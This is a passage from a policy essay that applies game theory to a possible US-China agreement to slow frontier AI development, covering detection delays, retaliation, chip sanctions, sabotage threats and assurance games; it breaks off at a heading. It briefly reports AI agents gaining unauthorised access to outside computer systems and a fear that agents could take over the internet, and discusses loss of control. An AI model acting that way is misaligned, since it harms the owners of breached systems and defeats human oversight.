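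The tasks are also easier to check than much real work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarised an MIT Technology Review report on some harder tests of judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing a promising line of research takes similar judgement, so AI may speed up experiments more than it improves the choice of experiments.

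Inside AI companies, useful task lengths seem to be much shorter than the benchmark suggests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares projections from METR's chart with figures OpenAI and Google reported for their own research work. For tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, the projected lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. A constant ratio would not change how fast a violator pulled ahead, but Naam found that the ratio was growing. Between June and October, OpenAI's internal figure rose much more slowly than the projections. If that continued, a violator who was alone in continuing development for six months would gain less in useful research than the factor of 3.2 suggests.

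### When the advantage lasts

If the victim resumed development after six months and both sides then advanced at the same speed, the ratio between their time horizons would stay at 3.2. Retaliation would stop the violator from getting further ahead but would not remove its lead.

The repeated prisoner's dilemma can include a lasting advantage. Suppose that each undetected round adds 0.5 to what the violator receives in every round after discovery. If the violation lasts k rounds, permanent retaliation then leaves the violator with 1 + 0.5k a round instead of 1. Complying is at least as good as violating when

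**δᵏ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P − 0.5k)**

With the standard payoffs, the right-hand side is 2/(4 − 0.5k), which rises with every round of delay, while δᵏ falls. With δ at 0.9, deterrence still works with a delay of two rounds, because 0.81 is more than 0.67, but fails with a delay of three, because 0.73 is less than 0.80. A lasting advantage thus reduces the longest delay at which deterrence works from six rounds to two.

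| Rounds before the other side responds | Lowest δ that deters if the gain does not last | Lowest δ that deters if each round adds 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| 4 | 0.84 | None |

After four undetected rounds, the violator receives 1 + 2, or 3, in every later round, the same as it would have earned by complying. It has also collected 5 in each of the first four rounds, so it does better by violating, however patient it is.

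The figure of 0.5 is only an illustration, but the same limit applies to any lasting gain. Retaliation stops deterring violations once the accumulated advantage equals the benefit of mutual restraint, which is 2 a round here. If each undetected round added 0.1, the advantage would reach 2 after twenty rounds.

The victim can also reduce the advantage by catching up. Suppose each undetected round again adds 0.5, but the victim removes half of the remaining advantage in every round after it responds. With δ at 0.9, the tolerable delay rises from two rounds to five. Catching up quickly can therefore deter violations almost as well as preventing a lasting advantage.

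### When a violation could end the game

A decisive advantage would leave the victim with no later rounds in which to catch up or retaliate. To include this possibility, suppose that a violation goes unnoticed for two rounds. With probability w, it then gives the violator a decisive advantage worth V. Otherwise the other side retaliates permanently, and the violator receives 1 a round from then on, worth 10 in total when δ is 0.9. The expected value of violating is

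5 + 4.5 + 0.81[wV + 10(1 − w)].

Complying is worth 30, so violating pays when

**w > 12.4/[0.81(V − 10)]**

| Value of a decisive advantage (V) | Chance of winning above which violating pays |
|---|---|
| 30 | 0.77 |
| 50 | 0.38 |
| 100 | 0.17 |
| 200 | 0.08 |

A prize of 30 is worth as much as permanent mutual compliance, so few governments would risk a stable agreement for it unless they were confident of winning. If the prize is worth 100, a chance of about one in six is enough to make the risk worthwhile.

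The two effects reinforce each other. If the violator keeps the lasting advantage from the previous example even when its attempt fails, it loses less by failing. With that advantage, a violator that goes undetected for two rounds gets 2 a round under retaliation, and violating is worthwhile once w exceeds 0.18 for a prize of 50, or 0.07 for a prize of 100.

These thresholds concern what governments believe, which may be wrong. An overconfident government could break an agreement that a better-informed one would keep. Its rival may doubt that anyone could win a decisive advantage, but still stop complying if it expects the overconfident government to try. A government that feared losing control of its own system would assign V a lower value.

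### How fast rivals catch up

The main argument against a decisive advantage is that AI leads have been short. In 2025 Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused without restraining anyone else, they thought the next closest developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up. In late 2026 the best open-weight models were Chinese and only some months behind the leading American systems.

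Followers can learn from a leader by reading its research, hiring its staff, stealing its files or using distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. Lifland and colleagues think that if an American company soon trained an AI system that could replace the best human researchers, China would probably be able to steal the training recipe, and maybe even the weights. The violator's rival could then close much of the gap without repeating every experiment.

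However, followers have caught up while companies were selling access to their best models and researchers were moving between employers. A violator would do better to publish nothing and keep the model inside a small, guarded project. The victim could still try espionage, but it couldn't distil the model without seeing its answers, so the six-month figure may underestimate how long it would need to catch up.

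The victim would have other advantages. It would still have the models it built before the agreement, which could help with research as soon as it resumed. It would also have far more computing power if the violator had used only hidden chips, but it might not if the violation was a large one on declared chips.

A better model does not immediately give a country more military or economic power either. Armed forces have to test new weapons, build them and train people to use them. A company can start using a model sooner, but it may still need new equipment, regulatory approval or reliable data. The gap Naam found between benchmarks and research work suggests that even AI companies, which have the most experience with these systems, do not get the full benefit immediately.

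Cyberattacks are the clearest exception because software can spread in hours and needs no factory. A state with a much better model might break into its rival's computers and slow the rival's recovery. It is less clear whether it could also stop the rival from retaliating by other means, since a country that has fallen behind in AI still has its army and its trade.

Britain took about five months to retaliate with chlorine after Germany first used it, and a Chinese company might need six months to catch up with an American one. But AI changes more in that time than gas warfare did. At today's speed, a few months of undetected violation would probably not give either country a decisive advantage. This would be much less certain if AI systems could replace the best human researchers. If automated researchers made progress ten times as fast, a six-month lead would equal five years of development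 at today's pace.

### How many rounds there would be

Retaliation can deter a violation only if there are later rounds in which to retaliate. The gas war continued for three and a half years after Ypres, and armies could respond to each other on almost any day. A round of an AI agreement might last a month or a quarter, depending on how long it takes to investigate a suspected violation and respond.

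Lifland and colleagues now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down substantially. Their simplest extrapolation gives the third quarter of that year, while one based on researchers' reported productivity gains gives the middle of 2028. If such a system decided the race at the end of 2027, only about four quarterly rounds, or twelve monthly ones, would be left.

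Restraint would unravel if governments knew the date of the last round. Nobody does, so restraint depends on how likely the race is to end soon. Suppose that two perfectly patient governments think there is an even chance that someone will win within a year, with the same risk every month. Then δ is 0.5^(1/12), or about 0.94 a month. If gains do not last, the standard payoffs require δᵏ to be at least 0.5, so the longest tolerable delay is 12 months. With these payoffs, this limit always equals the period in which the race has an even chance of ending, so if that period shrinks to three months, the limit does too.

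These limits are much tighter if the gains from a violation last. If each undetected month adds 0.5 to the violator's later payoffs, the longest tolerable detection delay falls from 12 months to three when the race has an even chance of ending within a year. When the race has an even chance of ending within three months, the limit falls from three months to one. Annual inspections would be far too slow in either case.

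The agreement would affect how long the race lasted. If both sides comply, neither gets close to a decisive advantage, and many more rounds follow. If each expects the other to violate, the race may soon be over, which gives both less reason to comply. Expecting either restraint or a race can therefore be self-fulfilling.

The AI Futures Project's plan is meant to last a decade or two, and a decade contains 40 quarterly rounds. But if the parties fixed the final day in advance, each would want to be ready to resume development first and might start early. They could reduce this problem by making the end depend on progress in safety research, or by agreeing on limits that would apply afterwards.

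### Whether smaller steps would help

Governments could also introduce restraint gradually. In 1960 the economist Thomas Schelling suggested dividing a one-off bargain into consecutive parts, so that each side would have a reason to keep its word on the first part to reach the next. Scher and colleagues likewise propose building up to their full agreement in stages.

Making the stakes smaller does not by itself make compliance more attractive. If every payoff is a tenth as large, the gain from a violation and the punishment for it shrink together, and δ must still be at least 0.5. Splitting a one-off bargain into steps helps because a party that violates early can lose the later steps. An agreement with many rounds already has this benefit, so splitting it further does not add it again.

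Starting small and then raising the stakes can help an agreement hold. Suppose all payoffs grow by 5% a round. A state then gains only a small amount by violating early, and it loses the larger benefits of later rounds. This has the same effect as increasing δ from 0.9 to 0.945 (0.9 × 1.05). If the gain from violating does not last, the tolerable delay in detecting a violation rises from six rounds to twelve. It falls back to six once the agreement reaches its full size, so by then the parties need monitoring that can detect a violation within six rounds.

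An agreement might begin with a register of chips and add limits on training later. The early steps would let inspectors practise while mistakes would still do little harm. However, a small violation is easier to miss and excuse, and a state could keep all the small promises while preparing to break the first large one.

The temptation to violate may also grow faster than the agreement. If better AI raised the payoff for violating alone from 5 to 7 and changed nothing else, the tolerable delay at δ = 0.9 would fall from six rounds to three. If a single secret training run could give one side a decisive advantage, the earlier steps would not make that run less tempting. The parties would have to set the threshold low enough that no state could get from there to a decisive advantage before the others noticed and responded.

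## How the other side can answer a violation

A government that has noticed a violation and decided to respond still needs a way to make the violator regret it. In war the obvious way was to do the same thing back, but some victims lacked the means.

### Victims who could not respond

Italian aircraft bombed Ethiopian civilians from the first day of the invasion in October 1935, and Ethiopia had far too few aircraft to bomb Italy in return. In the Korean War, UN aircraft bombed North Korean cities heavily, and North Korea had no real capability to retaliate, according to the IILJ draft. Japan used poison gas extensively from July 1937 in China, which had none. It hardly used gas against American or British troops, whose governments had large stocks and could have retaliated. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the ability to retaliate mattered.

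Outsiders did little to make up for the victims' weakness. The League of Nations imposed economic sanctions on Italy in November 1935 but left out oil, and Britain kept the Suez Canal open to Italian troopships. Italy captured Addis Ababa the following May, and the League lifted the sanctions in July. In June 1942 President Roosevelt warned Japan that the United States would retaliate in kind if it went on using gas against China. Japan reportedly continued on a smaller scale, and the United States never carried out the threat.

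Morrow judged that 11 early violations, including the attacks on Ethiopia and China, were worthwhile for the violator even if the victim retaliated. The number could be as high as 15, out of a total that the IILJ draft gives as 17 in its table and 19 in its text. All of these cases were exceptions to his statistical model, so they do not show how often early violations benefit the violator in general.

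Some of these violators gained an advantage by destroying the victim's means of retaliation at the outset. Germany wrecked much of the Soviet air force in the first days of its invasion in June 1941, and for years the Soviet Union could not answer German attacks on its cities. In Lebanon in 1982, Israel shot down 29 Syrian aircraft without losing any, and Syria then stopped flying there. A state that broke an AI agreement might likewise begin with a cyberattack on its rival's data centres.

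Other victims could have responded but did not. Three days after Pearl Harbor, the United States began sinking Japanese merchant ships without warning. The United States also depended on merchant ships to supply its forces across the Pacific, but Japan did not send its submarines against them. An attacker cannot count on such restraint. Morrow did not include this case among the 11.

Unequal power between enemies mattered less than these examples might suggest. Stronger states committed somewhat more violations than weaker ones, but the difference almost disappeared when both sides had ratified the relevant treaty. This is mildly encouraging for an agreement between unequal powers, provided the weaker one can still do some harm.

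### Resuming development

Either superpower could, without anyone's permission, answer a forbidden training run in kind by starting to train again. This would work quite differently from firing gas shells at an army that had fired them first.

Resuming frontier development would take time. A government would have to release its companies from the limit, and they would have to move chips and staff back to frontier work and complete a training run that might last months. With δ at 0.9 a month, the detection delay and the restart together can last no more than six months, so a three-month restart would leave inspectors three months to find the violation. If the violator's gain lasts, as in the earlier example, the maximum falls to two months, and a three-month restart would come too late even if inspectors found the violation at once.

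A country could restart faster by keeping its research teams together and its training plans ready. Its rival would then have to decide whether the country was preparing to retaliate or to violate the agreement first, since the preparations would look the same.

Resuming development does not hurt the violator directly either. Retaliating with gas injures the violator's soldiers, but a new training run in California does not damage a secret project in China. The violator loses only the benefit of its rival's restraint, and loses it gradually as the rival catches up. The rival also starts from behind, so a violator that expects to keep its lead may not be deterred.

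The response may also bring back the danger that led to the agreement. Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if developers use the time to make their systems safer. A country that retaliates by resuming development gives up this time for itself and for everyone else.

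A government might not carry out such a threat, because it would gain little by responding. In the standard payoffs, a state whose rival violates gets 0 if it keeps complying and 1 if it responds. If the added danger from a second unrestrained project lowered the payoff from responding by more than 1, the victim would do better to keep complying, and a rival that knew this could violate without expecting a response.

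In practice, governments may be more likely to carry out a threat to resume development too readily, after an ambiguous alarm or a trivial breach, than to have the threat disbelieved. Companies that had given up revenue would press for permission to resume, and officials who had disliked the agreement from the start would support them.

A state can respond to a violation in proportion to it. Suppose a Chinese company trained a model with 2 × 10²⁴ operations when the limit was 10²⁴. The United States could allow one American run of the same size and otherwise keep the agreement. This would fit the principle in international law that a state's countermeasures should be proportionate to the injury. But if runs of that size are dangerous, the response would double the number of dangerous runs. And if the Chinese government denied that the first run had broken the limit, it might treat the American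 run as a violation and respond in turn.

### Chips and trade

Retaliating on a different issue could hurt the violator without making any AI system more powerful. States at war showed little sign of regularly doing this, so peacetime trade law is a slightly better guide than the wartime record. In 2000 the World Trade Organization authorised Ecuador to suspend European intellectual property rights, up to $201.6 million a year, because the European Union had kept illegal restrictions on banana imports. Ecuador never used this authorisation, and doing so would probably have hurt its own economy as well.

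Suppose that trade penalties cost a violator c in every round after discovery, on top of the other side's return to development. If the gain from violating does not last, complying is at least as good as violating when

**δᵏ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P + c)**

The table shows the longest delay that still deters when δ is 0.9.

| Cost of the penalties per round (c) | Gain does not last | Each undetected round adds 0.5 |
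|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 rounds | 2 rounds |
| 1 | 8 rounds | 3 rounds |
| 2 | 10 rounds | 5 rounds |

Penalties help most in relative terms when the violator's advantage lasts, because they can offset an advantage that resuming development would leave in place.

The American penalty most often discussed is withholding AI chips. Feith says China's best chips are much less capable than America's and are falling further behind, partly because of export controls. Chhabra (2025) of Anthropic told a Senate committee that access to advanced chips and the tools for making them was the most significant controllable factor in whether China could close the gap. A government can also adjust this penalty in small steps by reducing the number or quality of chips a rival may buy.

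However, withholding new chips does not affect the chips a violator already has. A company in the middle of a forbidden training run could finish it before noticing any shortage.

The larger difficulty is that the United States has already used much of this leverage. Since October 2022, it has restricted chip exports to slow China's progress, as The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* recounts. A penalty that China suffers whether or not it complies gives it no reason to comply, so the United States would have to relax the controls as part of an agreement and restore them after a violation. By then, China might have stockpiled enough chips to get through the penalty, so the United States would have good reason to relax the controls slowly.

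China would have to believe both halves of that offer, and recent US policy makes this harder. In January 2026 the US government reopened a route for selling Nvidia's H200 chips to China, while Congress considered tighter limits on renting chips through the cloud. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) concluded that these steps sent mixed signals about US aims. On 2 December, Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* still described the US government as undecided between bargaining with China over the controls and enforcing them strictly, and considered a compromise more likely than either.

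China may not want the chips on offer, either. The Washington Times reported in May that no H200 sales were final and that the US commerce secretary had named China's own policy as an obstacle. If China is turning the chips down, it is less likely to fear losing access to them. But the H200 is not Nvidia's best chip, and China might value access to better ones more.

Past attempts at economic pressure were discouraging. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), a student prize essay, argues that American tariffs and export controls met none of the political scientist William Norris's three conditions for success. The state applying the pressure must need the trade less than its target does, the target must be unable to buy the same thing elsewhere, and the demand must be small enough for the target to accept. Between 2017 and 2024 China's share of direct US imports fell by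 eight percentage points, but total imports kept rising as companies moved their purchases to Vietnam, Mexico and Taiwan. The demand was also too large, the essay argues, because no amount of economic pain would make China accept permanent dependence on the United States.

A penalty for breaking an agreement might do better on the last condition. China would only have to return to a limit it had already accepted, which is much less than giving up its technological ambitions. Advanced chips are also harder to replace than most traded goods, though Chinese buyers have evaded the controls by smuggling chips and renting computing power in the cloud.

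Penalties also cost the side that imposes them. *How To Manage Tech Competition with China* (McFaul, 2026) puts the cost of sharply separating the two economies at more than $1 trillion in lost American sales over a decade. A threat to do so would be believable as a response to an attempt at a decisive advantage, but hardly as a response to one oversized training run. The threat of a smaller penalty would be more believable but might be too weak to deter a violation.

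China can also impose penalties. It controls roughly 70% of the world's supply of rare earth minerals, according to China Focus, and it restricted their export in 2025. China could respond to an American violation mainly by restricting exports again, since it has fewer advanced chips than the United States to resume the race with.

### The proposal to threaten throttling

The sanctions above would punish a state for breaking an agreement, whereas Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, propose using a threat to obtain one. They argue that China will not accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States must be prepared to threaten to throttle China's AI development. It would then give up throttling in exchange for pacing.

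China has little reason to accept a limit if it expects to catch up without an agreement, and more reason to accept one that binds both countries if it expects the United States to hold it back. American concessions on chips before the talks would therefore weaken the American position, because China could take the chips and keep racing.

One objection is that throttling may not work for long. Triolo accepts export controls as a policy tool but wants clearer definitions and thresholds. Critics in the same debate warn that overly broad restrictions could speed up Chinese self-reliance. Each year of restrictions gives Chinese chipmakers a protected market and another reason to improve. If they succeeded, the United States could no longer enforce the agreement by threatening or imposing restrictions. Supporters of the controls would reply that China has pursued self-sufficiency for years and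 would continue even if the chips became available.

The threat might also persuade China that the safety talks were a way to contain it. Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, reported that a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster had already warned that such talks could become another attempt at containment. Thorbecke wants to keep the talks separate from the economic contest so that existential risks do not become bargaining chips. Separation would also make a quarrel over tariffs less likely to bring down an AI agreement, but it would leave the parties with fewer ways to punish a violation.

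Goldstein and Salib have the better case if China would otherwise refuse any limit. Thorbecke is concerned with a more modest exchange of information about what each side fears, and a threat would probably do more harm than good to that exchange.

### Threatening sabotage

A state could also respond by attacking the forbidden project. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang made the best-known argument for this in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They called the idea "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

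If one state came close to controlling superintelligence alone, its rivals would have reason to fear for their survival, because that state might use the system against them or lose control of it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expected the rivals to sabotage the project before either could happen. The rivals might begin with spying and covert cyberattacks that spoil a training run, and go on to open attacks on power supplies or, as a last resort, missile strikes on data centres. If every state expects this, none gains much by trying for sole control. The three thought this was roughly the situation already, and recommended making it more stable by spelling out the steps of escalation and building data centres far from cities.

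Sabotage would avoid several weaknesses of resuming development. It would set the violator back directly, and the responding state would not need to catch up first or build a dangerous system of its own. A weaker state could also use it, and might be more willing to do so than a stronger one. China Books Review's *Before parity*, written in spring 2026, argued that China's incentive for sabotage grows the further behind it believes it is.

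One important weakness in the comparison with nuclear deterrence is timing. A nuclear power can retaliate after an attack because some of its missiles would survive, but saboteurs have to act before the rival project succeeds, while they are still unsure how close it is. If they wait for better evidence, they might lose the chance, so each side would be under pressure to strike early, perhaps at a project that was keeping to the limit.

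Sabotage may also only delay a project, because developers keep copies of their models and can move work to other sites. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq started a larger and more secret nuclear weapons programme based on a different technology. A government that expected sabotage would have reason to scatter and hide its chips. It would also have reason to refuse the inspections an agreement depends on, because saboteurs could use the inspectors' list of data centres to choose targets.

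Covert attacks also create noise. Training runs sometimes fail on their own, so a government that suspected sabotage could rarely be certain and might retaliate for an accident. A violator's engineers might also mistake a real attack for an ordinary fault, and the violator would then not learn that its violation had drawn retaliation.

How credible a threat is depends on the action threatened. States already spy on each other and break into each other's computers, so a threat to do more of it is credible. A missile strike on a data centre in a country with nuclear weapons could start a war, and nobody would expect one over a training run that exceeded a limit by a fifth. Between these, a cyberattack could in principle match the size of the violation, for example by disabling one cluster for a month. But malicious software can spread beyond its target, and the victim would see the damage without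 knowing that it was meant to be limited. Sabotage is therefore better suited to deterring an attempt at a decisive advantage than to enforcing a numerical limit from day to day.

### Unequal starting points

So far the two sides have benefited equally from complying. But the United States is ahead in AI, and an agreement could preserve or shrink that lead, depending on its terms.

Suppose first that both countries stopped where they were. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would restrict new training while preserving access to current, safe applications, so American companies could keep selling the better models. A limit on the speed of development would also preserve the American lead, because a country six months behind would stay behind. Under a common ceiling at the present American level, China could keep advancing until it caught up, which might take about half a year at its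 recent pace. The two countries would then have equally capable models, although the United States would still have more chips to run them on.

China has reason to suspect that Americans have one of the first two arrangements in mind. Amodei wrote that pacing could give developers time for safety work without sacrificing the American lead. China's foreign ministry dismissed the September calls for a slowdown as "fearmongering". *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, quoted Chinese experts who thought both sides of the American debate wanted to contain China. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, Leicht and Singer (2026) think that China's position reflects current geopolitics and may change if Chinese companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models.

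Many Americans would reject the common ceiling for the opposite reason. Anthropic argues in a policy paper that democracies must lead in AI so that they can shape its rules, and that their main task now is to avoid helping the Chinese Communist Party catch up. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that the United States would lose its competitive edge under a moratorium. People who hold this view would see parity as a loss even if China kept every promise.

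An unequal deal is also harder to enforce. Suppose mutual compliance is worth 4 to the United States and 2 to China, instead of 3 to each, and nothing else changes. With δ at 0.9, the United States would comply even if its violations went unnoticed for 13 rounds, but China would comply only if the United States could respond within two rounds. The next table shows what could improve China's incentive to comply. In the table, throttling lowers China's payoff from 1 to 0 when there is no agreement.

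| Terms offered to China | China's payoff from complying | China's payoff without an agreement | Longest delay that still deters China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second place | 2 | 1 | 2 rounds |
| Second place, with a threat of throttling | 2 | 0 | 4 rounds |
| Equal benefits | 3 | 1 | 6 rounds |
| Equal benefits, with a threat of throttling | 3 | 0 | 8 rounds |

In this example, a better offer to China does more to deter it than a threat does, and the two work best together. But as the United States' share shrinks from 4 to 3, the longest delay at which it is still deterred falls from 13 rounds to six. An agreement needs both parties, so the shorter of their two limits matters most, and an equal division makes that limit as long as possible. If China got no more from complying than from racing, no amount of monitoring would deter it.

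*Before parity* proposes a narrower bargain, prompted by Mythos, an Anthropic model unusually good at finding security flaws in software, which the company had released only to selected institutions. Whenever a new model crossed a defined threshold above the current state of the art, its owner would observe a "defensive catch-up period". The United States would start doing this now, and China would promise to show the same restraint if one of its models overtook America's.

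During that period, companies could repair their software before anyone used the new ability against them. China would benefit from repairs to global software, and the essay suggests offering some important Chinese firms closely supervised tests of their own code, run by Anthropic's engineers. The follower could then defend itself without receiving the model. This might make it less afraid of being second, and so less tempted to steal or sabotage the leader's work, while the leader would keep most of its advantage.

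The weakness of the arrangement is that the leader pays for it. Suppose that each period costs the country in front 2 and is worth 3 to the other, and that the United States expects to lead a fraction q of the time. On average it gains if 3(1 − q) is more than 2q, which requires q to be below 60%. When its own turn to wait comes, it has to give up 2 immediately in return for later benefits. With δ at 0.9 from one threshold to the next, it will do so only if

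**0.9[3(1 − q) − 2q]/(1 − 0.9) ≥ 2**

or if q is at most about 56%. A country that expects to stay ahead has little reason to join on these terms. Its own software would also become safer during the wait, however, and if that lowered the cost from 2 to 1, the United States would be willing to wait even if it expected to lead about 72% of the time.

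## Whether danger to the violator makes restraint easier

A state that shoots prisoners rarely endangers itself, except by risking retaliation. Gas was a partial exception. When Britain first released chlorine, at Loos in September 1915, the wind blew some of it back over the British trenches. Britain went on using gas, but increasingly fired it in shells and other projectiles that burst well away from its own men.

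A developer that races to build frontier AI may lose control of its own system, and the damage could begin in its own country. Breaking an agreement would then be dangerous for the violator even if the other side never noticed. This is the strongest reason to think restraint could be easier in AI than in war.

### From temptation to trust

Suppose that a side that races while the other complies can expect a harm of 3 to itself, which lowers its payoff from 5 to 2. If the other side is already racing, much of the danger exists anyway, so joining in adds only 0.5 and the payoff when both race falls from 1 to 0.5.

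| | B complies | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A complies** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 2 |
| **A races** | A gets 2, B gets 0 | A gets 0.5, B gets 0.5 |

The table leaves out the harm each state suffers from its rival's racing, because it suffers that harm whether it joins or not.

In a prisoner's dilemma played once, a state does better by violating, whatever its rival does. Here a state does better by complying if its rival complies (3 instead of 2), and by racing if its rival races (0.5 instead of 0). Game theorists call this an assurance game. Neither side wants to race alone, but each may race because it expects the other to.

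If A thinks B will comply with probability p, complying is worth 3p to A, and racing is worth 2p + 0.5(1 − p). Complying is at least as good when

**p ≥ 1/3**

A government that thought its rival as likely to comply as to violate should therefore comply, even if it cared little about the future, expected no later rounds and faced no threat of retaliation.

If racing alone does the racer harm c and joining a race adds harm j, complying is at least as good as racing when p is at or above the threshold (1 − j)/(c − 1 − j), provided that c is more than 2 and j is less than 1.

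| Harm from racing alone (c) | Harm added by joining a race (j) | Lowest chance of the other side complying that justifies restraint |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 0.5 | 71% |
| 2.5 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 33% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 20% |
| 3 | 0 | 50% |

If the harm from racing alone is less than 2, the prisoner's dilemma remains, but the temptation to race is weaker. With a harm of 1 and δ at 0.9, the tolerable delay in detecting a violation rises from six rounds to ten, or to eleven if joining a race still adds 0.5. To remove the temptation, the harm also has to grow with the prize for winning. If better AI raised the payoff for racing alone from 5 to 7, a harm of 3 would reduce it only to 4, and the temptation would return.

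When δ is 0.9, permanent mutual compliance is worth 30, so a harm of 3 is roughly what a government would lose on average from a 10% chance per round of losing everything. A government is no longer tempted to race alone once that chance exceeds about 7%.

In an assurance game, inspectors mainly reassure each state that its rival is complying, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma they deter states that would like to violate. A state that means to comply in an assurance game therefore has good reason to let inspectors in.

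Promises alone offer little reassurance. The economist Robert Aumann pointed out in 1990 that even a state planning to race would promise to comply if it benefited from the other side's compliance. A racer in the table does benefit, getting 2 if its rival complies and only 0.5 if its rival races too. A convincing signal must require a sacrifice that a racer would be unwilling to make.

### Who believes in the danger

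Some of the people building frontier AI say they see danger in racing ahead. Amodei said in September that he wanted to slow down because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and because, over the summer, AI agents from leading companies had gained unauthorised access to outside computer systems. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet, perhaps causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Axios quoted Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, as saying, "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race".

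Others doubt that the danger is close. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) cites the AI specialist Gary Marcus, who argued in June that Anthropic had shown only that programmers work faster with AI tools under human supervision. METR's later finding that AI is speeding up research weakens this objection, but faster research does not prove that developers will lose control of AI.

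The same analysis shows how a warning can fail to reassure a rival. Anthropic called for a global pause mechanism three days after filing confidentially for a stock market listing, and released two new models five days later. The Chinese analysts suggested that the company's reputation for safety would help it attract investors, and that its evidence of danger also advertised how advanced its technology was. They may be wrong about the motive. Anthropic's prospectus did warn that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. But the prospectus also described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, so a suspicious reader could find support in it for either view.

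### What Washington and Beijing say

Governments would have to keep an agreement, and the fears they have stated differ from the fear that a violator would endanger itself. After the May summit in Beijing, Bessent said the United States and China would discuss best practices "to make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models". Better security might address this fear of misuse by terrorists or criminals without slowing development.

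President Xi has come closer to describing a loss of control. In a speech in Shanghai in July, he urged countries to "ensure that AI is always under human control" (Xiao, 2026, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*). But he also spoke of preventing misuse, and a government can want AI under human control while believing that its own companies already keep it there. Xiao, who works at Tsinghua University in Beijing, noted that China had not publicly set out a clear agenda for the talks.

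Trump's public position gives little sign that he fears racing would harm the United States. On 29 September he presented a one-page voluntary accord signed by six American technology companies. It calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators, and leaves room for later laws. Basu summed up its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and letting companies police themselves. Three days later, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that he had turned down calls for cooperation, despite progress at his September summit with Xi.

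Experts in the two countries seem closer in their views than their governments are. The Center for International Security and Strategy's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* describes unofficial meetings that have continued for several years and covered loss of control. On the American side, Kelly, Beall and Elmgren sought common cause with China on the same risk in *Ahead of Beijing*. Kelly and Beall had worked on technology policy in the US government.

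Both governments must fear losing control for the danger to create an assurance game. If only the United States feared it, the danger would remove the temptation to violate for the United States, but China would keep the standard payoffs. China's compliance would still depend on the threat of retaliation. At δ = 0.9, the United States would have to respond to a violation within six rounds.

*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) favours "parallel" restraint, in which each country takes precautions for its own reasons. Its model is the 2024 statement by Presidents Xi and Biden that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Neither country made its policy depend on the other's. Parallel restraint works for precautions that a country would take anyway, such as testing an AI model before release. It could support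 a slowdown only if each government thought that joining a race was worse than falling behind (j > 1 in the example).

### Confidence in one's own side

A leader may believe that racing is dangerous and still think that his own side can do it safely. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants to slow down, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". He believes that AI can be built safely and that authoritarian states must not build it first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible.

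This kind of confidence can undo the assurance game in two ways. If a government thinks careful work reduces the harm from racing alone from 3 to 1.5, racing alone is worth 3.5 to it, and it is again tempted to violate. It may also think joining a race makes the world safer, because a careful developer that stays out leaves the lead to a careless one. If joining reduces the harm by 0.5 instead of adding 0.5, the trust needed for restraint rises from 33% to 60%.

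Both governments could believe they are the more careful side, although at most one can be right. Each would then see its own development as a precaution and the other's as a threat. Evidence about a rival's safety methods might therefore encourage restraint more than another general warning about AI would.

### Danger near an unknown point

The example also assumes that each round of racing carries a noticeable risk. That is plausible if danger rises smoothly with capability, as Amodei expects. Small accidents would then come before large ones, and governments could learn from them.

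Danger could instead be concentrated near a point that nobody can locate in advance. Suppose a government thinks there is an even chance that such a point lies within the next 20 steps of development, and that each step is equally likely to contain it. The risk in the first step is 2.5%. It rises after each safe step, but is still just under 5% at the twentieth. The temptation of 2 disappears only when the risk reaches about 7%, so the government would be tempted at every step, despite an even chance of disaster over the 20 steps. If it knew which step was dangerous, it would stop before reaching it.

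Experiments on climate cooperation support this concern. In 2012 Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg reported that groups of players usually avoided a shared loss when they knew the threshold that would trigger it, but usually failed to when it was uncertain. The players had only small sums at stake, so the result is at best suggestive of how governments would behave.

AI companies have already had trouble telling whether they have passed a dangerous point. In February, Anthropic (2026) described a "zone of ambiguity" in tests of whether its models could help someone make biological weapons. The models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But the tests did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial left the question open, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

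### The training pauses of 2026

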